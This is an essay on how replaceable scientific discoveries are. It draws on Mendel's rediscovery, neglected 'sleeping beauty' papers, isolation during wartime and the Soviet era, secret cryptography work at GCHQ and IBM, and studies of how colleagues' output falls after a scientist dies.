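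The historian Bowler argues in *Darwin Deleted* (2013) that natural selection would have come to prominence much later without Darwin, even though it looks like one of the clearest multiples. Alfred Russel Wallace reached the idea independently and sent Darwin his paper in 1858. But Bowler points out that Wallace's version differed from Darwin's and that he had only just thought of it, so any equivalent of *On the Origin of Species* would have appeared years after 1859. Bowler expects that biologists would have accepted evolution in the meantime but explained it in other ways. *A World Without Darwin*, the Science History Institute's review of the book, finds his case that natural selection would have been discovered independently in the early twentieth century convincing.

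Bowler's best evidence is the actual reception of natural selection. He had argued in an earlier book, *The Non-Darwinian Revolution*, that the generation after Darwin did not widely endorse the theory, even though they had Darwin's book-length case for it in the *Origin*. They would probably have paid even less attention to a short paper by Wallace.

This is good evidence about when biologists would have taken up natural selection, but not about when someone would have thought of it. Wallace had already thought of it, so the idea itself would hardly have been delayed. Its wide acceptance could plausibly have been delayed by half a century, but only if nobody had built on Wallace's paper. The *New Scientist* review of *Darwin Deleted* suggests that the shock Darwin's book caused may even have delayed the acceptance of evolution itself.

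### The core result and its form

In the cases of Einstein and Darwin, a rival had the core of the result but not the form that later scientists used. Church and Turing's proofs about the limits of mechanical procedures are another example. Church defined a mechanical procedure using the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, while Turing defined it using an imagined machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Turing also showed that the two definitions are equivalent, so the core result would have survived the loss of either man.

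Turing's version of the theorem was more useful than Church's. The logician Kurt Gödel doubted Church's definition of computability but found Turing's convincing. Turing also described a universal machine that could do the work of any other, given the right instructions, which is much closer to a programmable computer than anything in Church's paper. Without Turing, logicians would have had the theorem just as soon, but they might have waited longer for a reason to believe that it covered every possible procedure.

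A difference in form can determine whether an invention is useful. Lemley describes how Edison's early projector ran the film past the light without stopping, so the audience saw a blur. Francis Jenkins built a similar machine that held each picture still for a moment. His version became the basis of the film industry, and Edison's would have been a poor replacement for it.

For results like these, it helps to estimate two delays. Suppose a rival would have proved the same theorem a year later, but in a notation few people could follow, and a clearer version would have taken another ten years. Specialists who needed only the theorem would have lost one year, while everyone who needed the clearer version would have lost eleven.

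## Published results that were neglected and found again

Once a result is published, other people usually stop looking for it. But if hardly anyone reads it, the time until someone finds it again is a rough estimate of how much later it would have been found without its first discoverer. For example, mathematicians overlooked Camille Jordan's theorem about permutations for most of a century.

The second discoverer must also have worked independently, which is hard to establish when the first paper was available to read. This problem mostly doesn't arise with results that were kept secret.

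### Mendel's peas

In 1865 Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brünn (now Brno), described his experiments on peas to the town's natural science society, which printed his paper the next year. When he crossed yellow-seeded plants with green-seeded ones, all the hybrid seeds were yellow. When the hybrids then fertilised themselves, about a quarter of the next generation's seeds were green. In the modern explanation, each plant has two copies of the gene for seed colour and passes on one at random, so the chance of getting the green version from both pollen and egg is ½ × ½.

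In the spring of 1900, the botanists Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak published the same three-to-one ratio. Each said he had found it before reading Mendel.

Mendel's paper was accessible. Moore's *The “Rediscovery” of Mendel's Work* reports that more than 100 people and libraries received it, and that authors in several countries cited it as an ordinary study of plant hybrids. Mendel also wrote repeatedly to Carl Nägeli, a leading expert on hybrids. According to *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics*, Nägeli was the person best able to see the importance of the pea results, but he urged Mendel to study hawkweed instead. Hawkweed mostly makes seeds without fertilisation, and Mendel could not repeat his results with it.

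Tschermak has the weakest claim to have rediscovered Mendel's laws independently. *The Rediscovery of Mendel's Laws of Heredity* describes how he quickly wrote a summary of his own work after receiving the papers by de Vries and Correns. Moore adds that Tschermak contradicted himself about dominance and never explained why the ratio of dominant to recessive traits should be three to one.

De Vries's own counts fitted the theory badly. One of his crosses, between hairy and hairless campions, produced 99 hairy plants and 54 hairless ones. He described this ratio as two to one before 1900 and as three to one in 1900. If three to one were the true ratio, chance would produce a result this far off only about three times in a thousand. In his first paper of 1900 he did not mention Mendel, but he replaced his own terms, "active" and "latent", with Mendel's "dominant" and "recessive".

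Of the three men credited with rediscovering Mendel's laws in 1900, Correns has the best claim to have worked them out independently. He recalled that the explanation came to him "like a flash" as he lay awake one morning in the autumn of 1899, a few weeks before he read Mendel's paper. But *When Did Carl Correns Read Gregor Mendel's Paper?* (Rheinberger, 1995) reproduces a page of his notes, dated 16 April 1896, that summarises the paper and includes the three-to-one ratio. Rheinberger thinks Correns probably missed the paper's importance and may have forgotten it. Reading it could still have helped him in 1899. *Recognizing Mendel* (Zevenhuizen, 2021) notes that historians still disagree about all three men.

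Estimates of replaceability depend heavily on whether people found the laws anew or had read Mendel and repeated his experiments, although Correns later wrote that this made no difference to science. If all three botanists needed Mendel's paper, biologists would have waited longer than 34 years for the laws without it. They probably would not have waited much longer, because William Bateson in England was already analysing how distinct traits pass to hybrids. Historians also credit the American William Spillman with finding the laws independently in wheat at about the same time.

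One can read this episode as evidence that Mendel was very hard to replace. If the probability of rediscovery had been 10% a year from 1866 onwards, the chance of 34 years passing without one would have been only 3%. At 2% a year, it would have been 50%. But one can also conclude that Mendel's publishing first changed very little, because several people were close to the same result in 1900 and hardly anyone had used his version before then.

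Both readings can be right, since h was probably much lower in 1870 than in 1900. Between those years biologists learned a great deal about cells and fertilisation, which gave them reasons to care about Mendel's ratios. Moore argues that Mendel was trying to explain how hybrids form, not how heredity works, and that his successors formulated the laws named after him. If he is right, part of the 34-year delay was the time it took for someone to ask a different question. Mendel may have been almost irreplaceable in 1866, but losing him might have delayed genetics by only a few years, or not at all.

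### Results that people knew but did not believe

Other famous delays are much weaker evidence about rediscovery. In the 1940s the American geneticist Barbara McClintock concluded from maize crosses that some genetic elements move from one place on a chromosome to another. Most geneticists thought genes had fixed positions, and many who heard her argument dismissed it. Geneticists accepted it in the 1970s, after other researchers found mobile DNA in bacteria.

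Geneticists took about 30 years to accept McClintock's discovery of mobile genes. The work on bacteria is better evidence than this delay of how much later the discovery would have come without her. That work began in the late 1960s and used different methods, so someone else would probably have discovered mobile genes about 20 years after she did.

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. They had been arguing about it for decades, so they did not need to rediscover it, but they lacked a convincing mechanism and good evidence from the ocean floor. Surveys of the ocean floor might have led them to the idea even if Wegener had never proposed it, but we can't tell from the 50-year delay in accepting it when that would have happened.

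### Papers that gain citations late

Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if others ignore it for years and then suddenly start to cite it. The term comes from *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004), a search of about 20 million articles published since 1980. Of roughly a million articles from 1988, only 48 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 in the next four.

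*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015), a later search, used the same limit for the first ten years but required at least five citations a year over the next ten. In physics, 389 of 1.04 million papers (about 0.04%) qualified. The rates in chemistry and in engineering and computer science were slightly lower. More than half of the qualifying papers were about applications, so the neglect may have delayed some useful technology.

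The results depend on the cut-offs. To avoid choosing any, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised a "beauty coefficient", B. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year t up to the best one, they take the gap between the line, ℓₜ, and the actual citations, cₜ, and divide it by cₜ, or by 1 if the paper had no citations that year. B is the sum:

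B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ).

A paper whose citations rise steadily has a B of 0. If a paper has no citations for ten years and then 20 in the year it turns ten, the line rises by two a year and B is 0 + 2 + 4 + ... + 18 = 90. That score would put the paper in the top 1% of the 22.4 million that Ke and colleagues examined.

"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" (2015) scored papers on how long they were neglected and how heavily they were then cited. It found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, and so no typical length of neglect. Among the 15 papers with the highest scores, the wait ranged from 46 to 101 years, with a median of 67, but the score favours long waits. About 80% of the top 1,000 papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A 1958 method for making graphite oxide, for example, became popular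 in the 2000s because it was useful for making graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

Some of these late revivals may be luck. Burrell (2005) argued in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* that random citing would produce some of them, and a simulation in *A mathematical theory of citing* produced one. But chance doesn't seem able to explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest beauty coefficient (B) was 30, whereas one real paper scored 1,722.

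A more serious problem for estimating replaceability is that scientists often use a result without citing the original paper. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) gives the example of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising many variables with a few. Citations took off in 2002, but nobody had to rediscover the method, which had been in ordinary use for decades. A 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics also had few citations for half a century. Nobody had to rediscover that result either, because physicists had argued about it from the start, and it had made a headline in the New York Times.

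Van Raan's most extreme case is closer to a true rediscovery. In 1986 Larry Romans published a model in supergravity, a theory that combines gravity with particle physics. No one but Romans cited it for ten years. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski independently found the same phenomenon, and a colleague remembered the old paper only after that. Because Romans's paper seems not to have sped up the rediscovery, the nine-year gap is a fairly good estimate of how much longer physicists would have waited without him.

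In 1881, Simon Newcomb published a paper noting that in many collections of numbers, far more begin with 1 than with 9. The paper was neglected, and Frank Benford reported the pattern again in 1938. It is now called Benford's law. Both men first noticed that the early pages of books of logarithms were the most worn, a clue that anyone who used such a book could have seen. *On (Newcomb-)Benford's law* (2026) contrasts mathematicians' long failure to appreciate Newcomb's paper with physicists' quick interest in Benford's.

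### Why good results go unused

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber collected cases in which scientists had resisted new discoveries. *Forsaking your own* (2025) lists some of the reasons he gave for this resistance: the discovery conflicted with prevailing ideas, it came from another specialty, or its author had low standing. Mendel, an amateur writing to a famous professor, fits the last reason. The same work describes how the early studies of delayed recognition by Eugene Garfield, who founded the main citation index, received little attention until van Raan gave the subject a catchier name.

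The molecular biologist Gunther Stent gave a different explanation in 1972. He called a discovery premature if scientists could not connect it to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. In 1911, for instance, Peyton Rous showed that a filtered extract from a chicken's tumour could give another chicken cancer. The cause was a virus, but Rous could not isolate it. According to Works in Progress, scientists recognised his study only after 1951, when researchers isolated a virus that causes leukaemia in mice.

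Resistance and prematurity have different implications for replaceability. If colleagues reject a result out of prejudice, somebody less prejudiced might have found it at any time. If the result is premature, h may stay close to zero until the missing steps appear and then rise quickly, as it seems to have done before 1900. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because colleagues who reject a premature result may have good reasons.

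Unusual work seems to wait longer for recognition. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas*, studied 733,648 physics papers and counted a paper as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. Novel papers made up 59% of those with the longest delays but 38% of those recognised at once. So the contributions with the fewest rivals may also be the slowest to be used. Tao and colleagues also found long delays in a third of highly cited papers and in hardly any little-cited ones, but this is partly an artefact of their measure of delay, the beauty coefficient, which rises with a paper's peak number of citations.

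Some results, including some in machine learning, go unused because nobody can find them. The mathematics of branching processes, which describes how families or chain reactions grow or die out, dates from the mid-nineteenth century, and Simkin and Roychowdhury count at least six rediscoveries. They also tried to find out who first connected this mathematics to the theory of random networks. Four experts, each recommending the next, led them to a paper from 1990, but a web search then found one from 1985.

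When poor search is the cause of neglect, h may have been quite high all along. Zipf's law, about how often people use common and rare words, had at least three discoverers, one by 1916, one in 1928 and one in 1935. Losing any one of them would probably have delayed linguistics by about a decade at most.

### Results that arrive too early

Suppose a chemist publishes a result in 2000 that others would have found in 2020. If people start using it at once, the chemist has brought it forward by 20 years. If they ignore it until 2018, the gain is two years. If they find it for themselves in 2020 and only then notice the old paper, there is no gain. So a researcher can be decades ahead of everyone else without changing when the result comes into use.

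An early paper can still help the people who eventually take it up. Mendel had carefully examined nearly 13,000 plants, and his paper gave the botanists of 1900 a clearer account than some of them had reached alone. Moore thinks the priority dispute between de Vries and Correns made the work famous. An author can also try to get a result used sooner by explaining it to people who could use it. Mendel did little to promote his work apart from sending out copies of the paper and writing to Nägeli, and he had no students to carry it on.

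### Results that nobody found again

Neglected results that were never found again are missing from both the citation studies and Potter's list of inventions. Ke and colleagues left out 12.8 million of the 35.2 million papers in their database because those papers had no citations. Some were too recent to have been cited, and most of the rest probably contain nothing important, but nobody knows how many contain valuable results.

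Leaving out results that nobody has found again yet can make waits look far too short. If 1,000 neglected results each had a 1% chance per year of being found again, other people would find about 395 of them within 50 years, after an average wait of 23 years. A historian who studied only those cases would put the average wait at 23 years, when the true average is 100.

Lists of sleeping beauties also have the opposite bias. Van Raan's 2015 search required ten years of neglect, so it excluded any result found again after three years. One cannot calculate an average counterfactual delay from the waits on these lists without knowing how many results are missing at each end of the range.

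## Research communities cut off by war, politics and secrecy

If war or censorship keeps two communities from reading each other's work, a discovery in one doesn't stop the search in the other. Historians can then see directly how many results both communities found and how long the second community took.

That wait is usually longer than the counterfactual delay. Suppose American and Soviet mathematicians each have a 5% chance a year of proving a theorem. If a Soviet mathematician proves it and the Americans never hear, they will take 20 years on average to prove it themselves. But if that mathematician had never lived, other Soviet mathematicians would have been working on it too, and the average wait would have been about ten years. Leaks between the communities have the opposite effect, because they speed up the second discovery.

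Two communities that separated recently also share textbooks, methods and lists of open problems. If both reach the same result, that is weak evidence that scientists with a different history would have reached it too. It is better evidence that a community would have reached the result after losing a single scientist, because the remaining scientists would have had the same background.

### The First World War

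Before the First World War, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but by 1917 it took about 500 days. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, took these figures from the stamps that librarians put on each issue. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers and kept them out of many international conferences. The boycott officially ended in 1926.

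After 1914, scientists cited much less recent research from the enemy camp. Estimates by Iaria and colleagues imply that its share of citations fell by roughly half. They report a fall of 85%, but they measured this relative to the share for research from home, which rose. Measured this way, a fall can exceed 100%, and it was 131% for the most-cited 1% of research. Citations to the enemy camp's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, so the main cause was probably that scientists had not seen the new work, not that they refused to cite it.

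To find out whether the two camps also began to work on different things, Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of their papers, all translated into English. They used latent semantic analysis, which learns from nearly 80,000 titles which words tend to appear in similar contexts. It can tell, for example, that a title with "manifold" in it is probably close to one with "topology". Each title becomes a list of numbers, and the similarity of two titles a and b is

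Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²),

which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For each paper, the team found the most similar title of the previous five years from home, from allied countries and from the enemy camp.

Similarity to papers from the enemy camp fell sharply after 1914, by an average of about half a standard deviation relative to similarity to papers from home. It began to recover in the 1920s but did not return to its pre-war level until 1930. Similarity to papers from allied countries did not change significantly. Leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in making weapons, hardly changed the results.

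Papers from the two camps became less similar, although a strong version of inevitability implies that the state of knowledge in 1914 would have kept them similar. The decline is evidence against that version, but it does not show that independent discovery was rare. Before the war, a German physicist who read a British paper might have tested or extended it in a paper with a similar title. Isolation ended such replies, so similarity would have fallen even if the two camps had made the same discoveries independently as often as before. The comparison also covers only five years, so it would miss a German paper that reached a British result seven years later.

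The effect on productivity is more informative. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, while American biologists had relied more on American research. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Losing access to German journals should have done much less harm if Americans could quickly have made the same discoveries themselves. The decline was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Rivals evidently did not replace the missing work fast enough to prevent a loss, even though important results may attract more of them.

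### Soviet and American mathematics

Soviet mathematicians were isolated for much longer. In 1936 the Communist Party newspaper Pravda attacked the mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his best results for foreign journals. From then on, his colleagues published almost exclusively in Soviet journals and in Russian. The authorities opened the letters they sent abroad, and for much of the Cold War a mathematician needed special permission to publish in the West.

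By the 1980s Soviet and American mathematicians had quite different specialities. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted papers published between 1984 and 1989. Americans published about three times as many as Soviets overall, but there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations and only one for every 17 in statistics.

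Borjas and Doran attribute much of this to a few founders. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted students such as Vladimir Arnold and had no equivalent in the United States. In America, John Milnor and Raoul Bott started a line of work on the topology of manifolds that Soviet mathematicians never matched. If whole specialities depend on who happens to start them, losing a founder could mean losing far more than the founder's own theorems. But some of the differences had other causes. Soviet mathematicians had less money for computers, and an American mathematician who knew some of them told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous in the Soviet Union.

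When contact resumed around 1990, some Americans found that Soviet mathematicians had knowledge that the Americans had lacked for decades. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the New York Times that he had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help, without success. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Diaconis expected that the two of them could now solve it, so the Soviet work seems to have supplied the right methods rather than a finished answer.

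Separated communities have also made the same discovery within a few years of each other. Levin in Moscow and Cook in Toronto reached roughly the same theorem about hard computing problems at about the same time. In 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had found a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary. Soviet rockets had already detected it in 1959, only about two years before the satellite did. English translations of the Soviet reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961, but the Americans had apparently not read them.

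The share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Even the share that went to papers written before the Soviet collapse rose to about 40% above its earlier trend. This suggests that many old Soviet results were new and useful to Americans, though Americans may have cited some of these papers because they learned that the Soviet work came before an equivalent American result. Some of the increase may also have come from émigrés citing their own earlier work.

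The total number of American mathematics papers stayed close to the earlier trend. Borjas and Doran predicted from that trend that American mathematicians would publish about 9,480 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published about 8,870, and Soviet émigrés in the United States added another 370. The Americans whose work most resembled Soviet mathematics published over 1,000 fewer papers a year than predicted, probably because the number of research jobs barely grew and the émigrés took some of them. The émigrés therefore replaced much of the lost output, but they did not necessarily prove the theorems that the displaced Americans would have proved.

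Clancy offers two explanations for why the new knowledge did not affect American mathematics more. The most important Soviet ideas may already have reached the West, or Americans may have found them independently. To find out, he suggests taking the 100 most-cited Soviet mathematics papers that did not reach the West and checking how many had a Western equivalent, but nobody seems to have done this.

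The count would be a good test of his own estimates. If 100 isolated Soviet results from 1970 each had a 2.5% chance per year (h) of being rediscovered in the West, about 60 would still have no Western equivalent in 1990. With an h of 10%, about 12 would. The papers would have to be chosen by how often Soviet authors cited them before 1990, because later Western citations would favour results that the West had lacked.

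### Public-key cryptography

Secret research can provide exact dates for both discoveries of the same idea. In traditional encryption, the sender and receiver need the same secret key and must find a safe way to exchange it. In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps private the second key needed to read it.

James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in a secret paper in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon added another. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States, along with a way for two strangers to agree on a key. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman then published RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. According to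 the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997.

The table also includes differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes.

| Result | Secret discovery | Open publication | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
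| RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977–78 | About 4 years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 1974–76 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Less than 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

The British dates are probably right, but the evidence is not ideal. Campbell reports in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* that GCHQ released only electronic versions of selected papers, which the historian Judith Field found "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Diffie nevertheless accepted the British claim. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) dates Ellis's paper to 1960, apparently a mistake for 1970. A former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) also claimed that his agency had public-key methods in the early 1970s. Nobody has verified this, and Campbell suspects that the NSA may have got the idea from GCHQ, so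 it should not count as a third discovery.

Mathematicians at GCHQ were slow to turn the idea into a method. Cocks (2008) recalls that several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful. The open community, which had far more people, took only about a year to get from Diffie and Hellman's paper to RSA. This is only one comparison, but it is what we would expect if h rises with the number of people looking.

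GCHQ could not have replaced Diffie and Hellman in practice, because it kept its discoveries secret and made little use of them. Without those discoveries, the world would have had public-key cryptography at almost exactly the same time. Williamson wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. According to Schneier, the British team did not think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. A leading American designer of systems for verifying arms-control treaties first learned of such signatures from Scientific American, and by 1986 RSA was in monitoring equipment around a Soviet nuclear test site.

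### Differential cryptanalysis

An IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES combines the message with a secret key k using an operation called "exclusive or", written ⊕, for which

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The key cancels out when an attacker takes the difference between two messages, so an attacker who has both messages encrypted can follow that difference into a scrambling step without knowing the key. Some differences are more likely than others to come out of that step, and with enough pairs of messages the attacker can use these patterns to work out the key.

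In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) revealed that he and the rest of the IBM team knew this method by 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the method secret. The NSA must have known of it by then, but Coppersmith does not say whether the agency knew before IBM.

Outsiders took a long time to find the method, and then several found it almost at once. Bert den Boer published some of the ideas in 1988, the year Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their work. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before Biham and Shamir did. Den Boer and Murphy were both attacking FEAL, a new Japanese cipher. Biham and Shamir (1993) say in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that FEAL also prompted the first version of their attack. So h seems to have risen sharply once researchers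 had a weaker cipher to study, and its average over the whole 16 years is a poor estimate of its value before or after that.

IBM's discovery of differential cryptanalysis may have delayed its rediscovery. For more than a decade, outsiders who wanted to break codes studied DES, which IBM had strengthened against this attack. Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to the structure of DES would have made it much weaker. If the IBM team had not known about the attack, DES would probably have been more vulnerable to it, and someone might have noticed the method sooner.

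### Which secrets become public

These four lags are a biased sample of secret discoveries, and they make secret work look more replaceable than it is. According to Campbell, Ellis wrote that agencies normally reveal a secret only when keeping it has no further benefit. The benefit most clearly ends once an outsider has published the same result. Coppersmith's team likewise disclosed its work only after Biham and Shamir had published. Discoveries that no outsider has made are therefore the most likely to stay secret.

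Outsiders have also made discoveries that insiders apparently missed. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which needs less data to break DES than the differential method. As far as Coppersmith could remember, IBM's design criteria did not include the rule that would have better protected DES against linear cryptanalysis. That suggests the team had not discovered the attack, although its members were not free to discuss everything they knew. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he refused to say.

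## What colleagues lose when scientists die or are dismissed

When a scientist dies in mid-career, nobody has yet found the results they would have produced, whereas war and secrecy can only keep people from using results that someone has already found. Economists have used such deaths to measure how well colleagues manage without the scientist.

Sudden deaths, such as from a heart attack, provide a natural experiment because chance decides who loses a colleague and when, regardless of how well the survivor's research is going. Collaborations that end for other reasons are less useful evidence. Two scientists may stop working together because their project is failing, and if they then publish less, the failing project may have caused both the separation and the decline.

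### Difference-in-differences

Comparing a colleague's output before and after a scientist's death can be very misleading, even when the death is sudden. In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) studied immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008, including 35 who were both highly productive and highly helpful to others. He counted the papers that their coauthors wrote each year without them, giving more weight to papers in highly cited journals, and did the same for the coauthors of similar immunologists who had not died.

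| Coauthors of | Yearly output before | Yearly output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunologists who died | 8.26 | 11.25 | +2.99 |
| Similar immunologists who had not died | 8.26 | 13.94 | +5.68 |

The bereaved coauthors published more after the deaths than before, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that losing a leading colleague did them good. But the other coauthors' output rose by almost twice as much over the same period. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

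2.99 − 5.68 = −2.69.

By this estimate, the deaths left the coauthors' output 2.69 below the 13.94 they would otherwise have reached, a loss of about 19%.

The method assumes that without the deaths, both groups' output would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the two groups' output was changing at the same rate before the deaths. The comparison group must also be unaffected by the deaths. The method overstates the loss if members of that group win grants that the bereaved coauthors would have won, and understates it if the deaths reduce the comparison group's output too.

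### Losing a star coauthor

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 American life scientists who stood out for their funding, citations, patents or honours, about 5% of the profession. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The team excluded another 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated. The 112 scientists had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools, and the team matched nearly all of these coauthors with similar coauthors of elite scientists who had not died.

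After the deaths, the coauthors' output, weighted by journal, fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. Some of this was work they would have done jointly with the star. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5%. The average star had 47 of these coauthors, so the loss in their separate work was as large as if two or three of them had stopped publishing.

The fall in the coauthors' output took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing, whereas grief would probably have had its worst effect at the start and then faded. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors took some time to use up the star's last ideas, and that many did not feel the loss until they next had to apply for a grant. Interrupted projects cannot explain much of the fall either, because on average a coauthor and the star had last published together about nine years before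 the death.

The star might have supplied ideas or connections. To test for ideas, the team compared the subject keywords on each coauthor's papers with those on the star's. Their estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors whose keywords overlapped most with the star's, and about 6% for the rest, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Losses were no larger for coauthors at the star's institution, the star's former trainees, or coauthors of stars with close ties to the panels that award government grants. This makes ideas the likelier explanation, but the team could not rule out other kinds of influence, such as a star's sway with journal editors.

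### Helpful colleagues

Oettl's wider study covered 149 immunologists who had died. He counted a scientist as productive if they had ever been in the top 5% of their field for both citations and journal-weighted papers, and as helpful if, in at least one year, they were among the 20% whom authors thanked most often in *The Journal of Immunology*.

When an immunologist who was both productive and helpful died, their coauthors' journal-weighted output fell by 16% relative to that of coauthors who had lost an ordinary immunologist. The fall was 14% if the dead scientist had been helpful but not especially productive. Coauthors of productive scientists who were not especially helpful did no worse than coauthors of ordinary ones. The coauthors' papers differed in quality, measured by journal and citations, but not in number.

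The effect also depended on the kind of help the scientist had given. Losing someone whom authors thanked for advice and criticism cut output by about 15% more than other losses did, while losing someone who had supplied materials such as cells or antibodies cut it by 10% more. Losing someone who had given technical assistance had no clear additional effect. Oettl had expected this pattern, because a laboratory can find another supplier of antibodies more easily than another good critic.

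If Oettl is right, a scientist's own publications are a poor guide to how much colleagues would lose without them. The helpful but less productive immunologists had published about half as many papers as the productive but less helpful ones. However, the latter group included only 17 scientists. Oettl also calculated his margins of error as if the dozens of coauthors of one dead scientist were separate pieces of evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

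### Teams of inventors

People can be hard for their collaborators to replace even if they are not stars. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) linked patents to American tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. These were mostly ordinary inventors, averaging 2.5 patent applications each. The researchers matched each of them with a living inventor of the same age who had the same number of applications, then compared the 14,150 surviving co-inventors of the dead with 13,350 co-inventors of the living.

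Eight years after the death, the survivors were earning 4% (about $7,000 a year) less than they otherwise would have. Their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%. The gap grew gradually, as one would expect if the survivors had lost future inventions and not just the project they were working on.

Most of the fall in survivors' patents was in joint work with the dead inventor. The loss was greater for pairs who had worked together extensively. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners gradually build up skills and knowledge that are useful only with each other. An equally able newcomer would lack these, so finding another good inventor would not immediately make up the survivor's loss. The loss to the rest of the world might be smaller, though, because a rival firm could have patented some of the missing inventions.

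### Whether the partners had similar expertise

Azoulay and colleagues could compare only the most similar quarter of coauthors with everyone else. In *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, Si and Wang (2026) looked at the whole range of similarity. They identified 63 prominent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and followed 9,263 pairings of these scientists with their coauthors.

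They measured how far apart two scientists' expertise was from the journals in which they published. Two journals are close if they cite the same other journals in similar proportions. Let p(a) be the share of one scientist's papers that appeared in journal a, q(b) the share of the other's that appeared in journal b, and d(a, b) the distance between the journals, from 0 to 1. The distance between the scientists is then

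D = Σ p(a) × q(b) × d(a, b),

summed over all pairs of journals. If one scientist publishes only in journal A, the other publishes half in A and half in B, and the two journals are 0.6 apart, D is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Si and Wang left out the pair's joint papers, which would have made any two collaborators look alike.

They then compared the closest 40% of coauthors and the most distant 15% with the 45% in between.

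| Yearly output after the death, relative to the middle group | Closest coauthors | Most distant coauthors |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | −11.1% | −13.5% |
| Papers with above-median citations | −13.3% | −9.8% |
| Papers in the top 15% by citations | −10.6% | No clear difference |
| Papers weighted by journal | −18.3% | No clear difference |

Both the closest and the most distant coauthors published fewer papers, but only the closest coauthors' output of high-quality work fell. Si and Wang suggest that close partners share the detailed understanding needed for the best work, while distant partners provide skills the survivor lacks. A cell biologist who relied on one statistician might publish fewer papers without that statistician but have just as many good ideas.

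The result for close coauthors is more secure than the one for distant coauthors. When Si and Wang followed the distant coauthors on their own, they found no statistically significant change ten years after the death. A test for a U-shape, with larger losses at both ends than in the middle, was also inconclusive (p = 0.16). They chose the boundaries between the groups after looking at the data, although other boundaries gave similar results. Everyone in the study had lost a coauthor, so the percentages compare each group's losses with those of the middle group, not with the output of scientists who had lost nobody.

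Although the timing of the scientists' deaths was random, who had worked with whom was not. Close and distant coauthors may therefore differ in other ways, such as how easily they can find new partners. So the study provides stronger evidence that the harm from losing a colleague varies among coauthors than that distance causes the variation.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to dismiss Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants. The law affected universities because most German professors were civil servants. By 1940 German and Austrian universities had lost 15% of their physicists, 14% of their chemists and 19% of their mathematicians. The physicists they lost had received 64% of all citations to papers published before 1933 by physicists at these universities.

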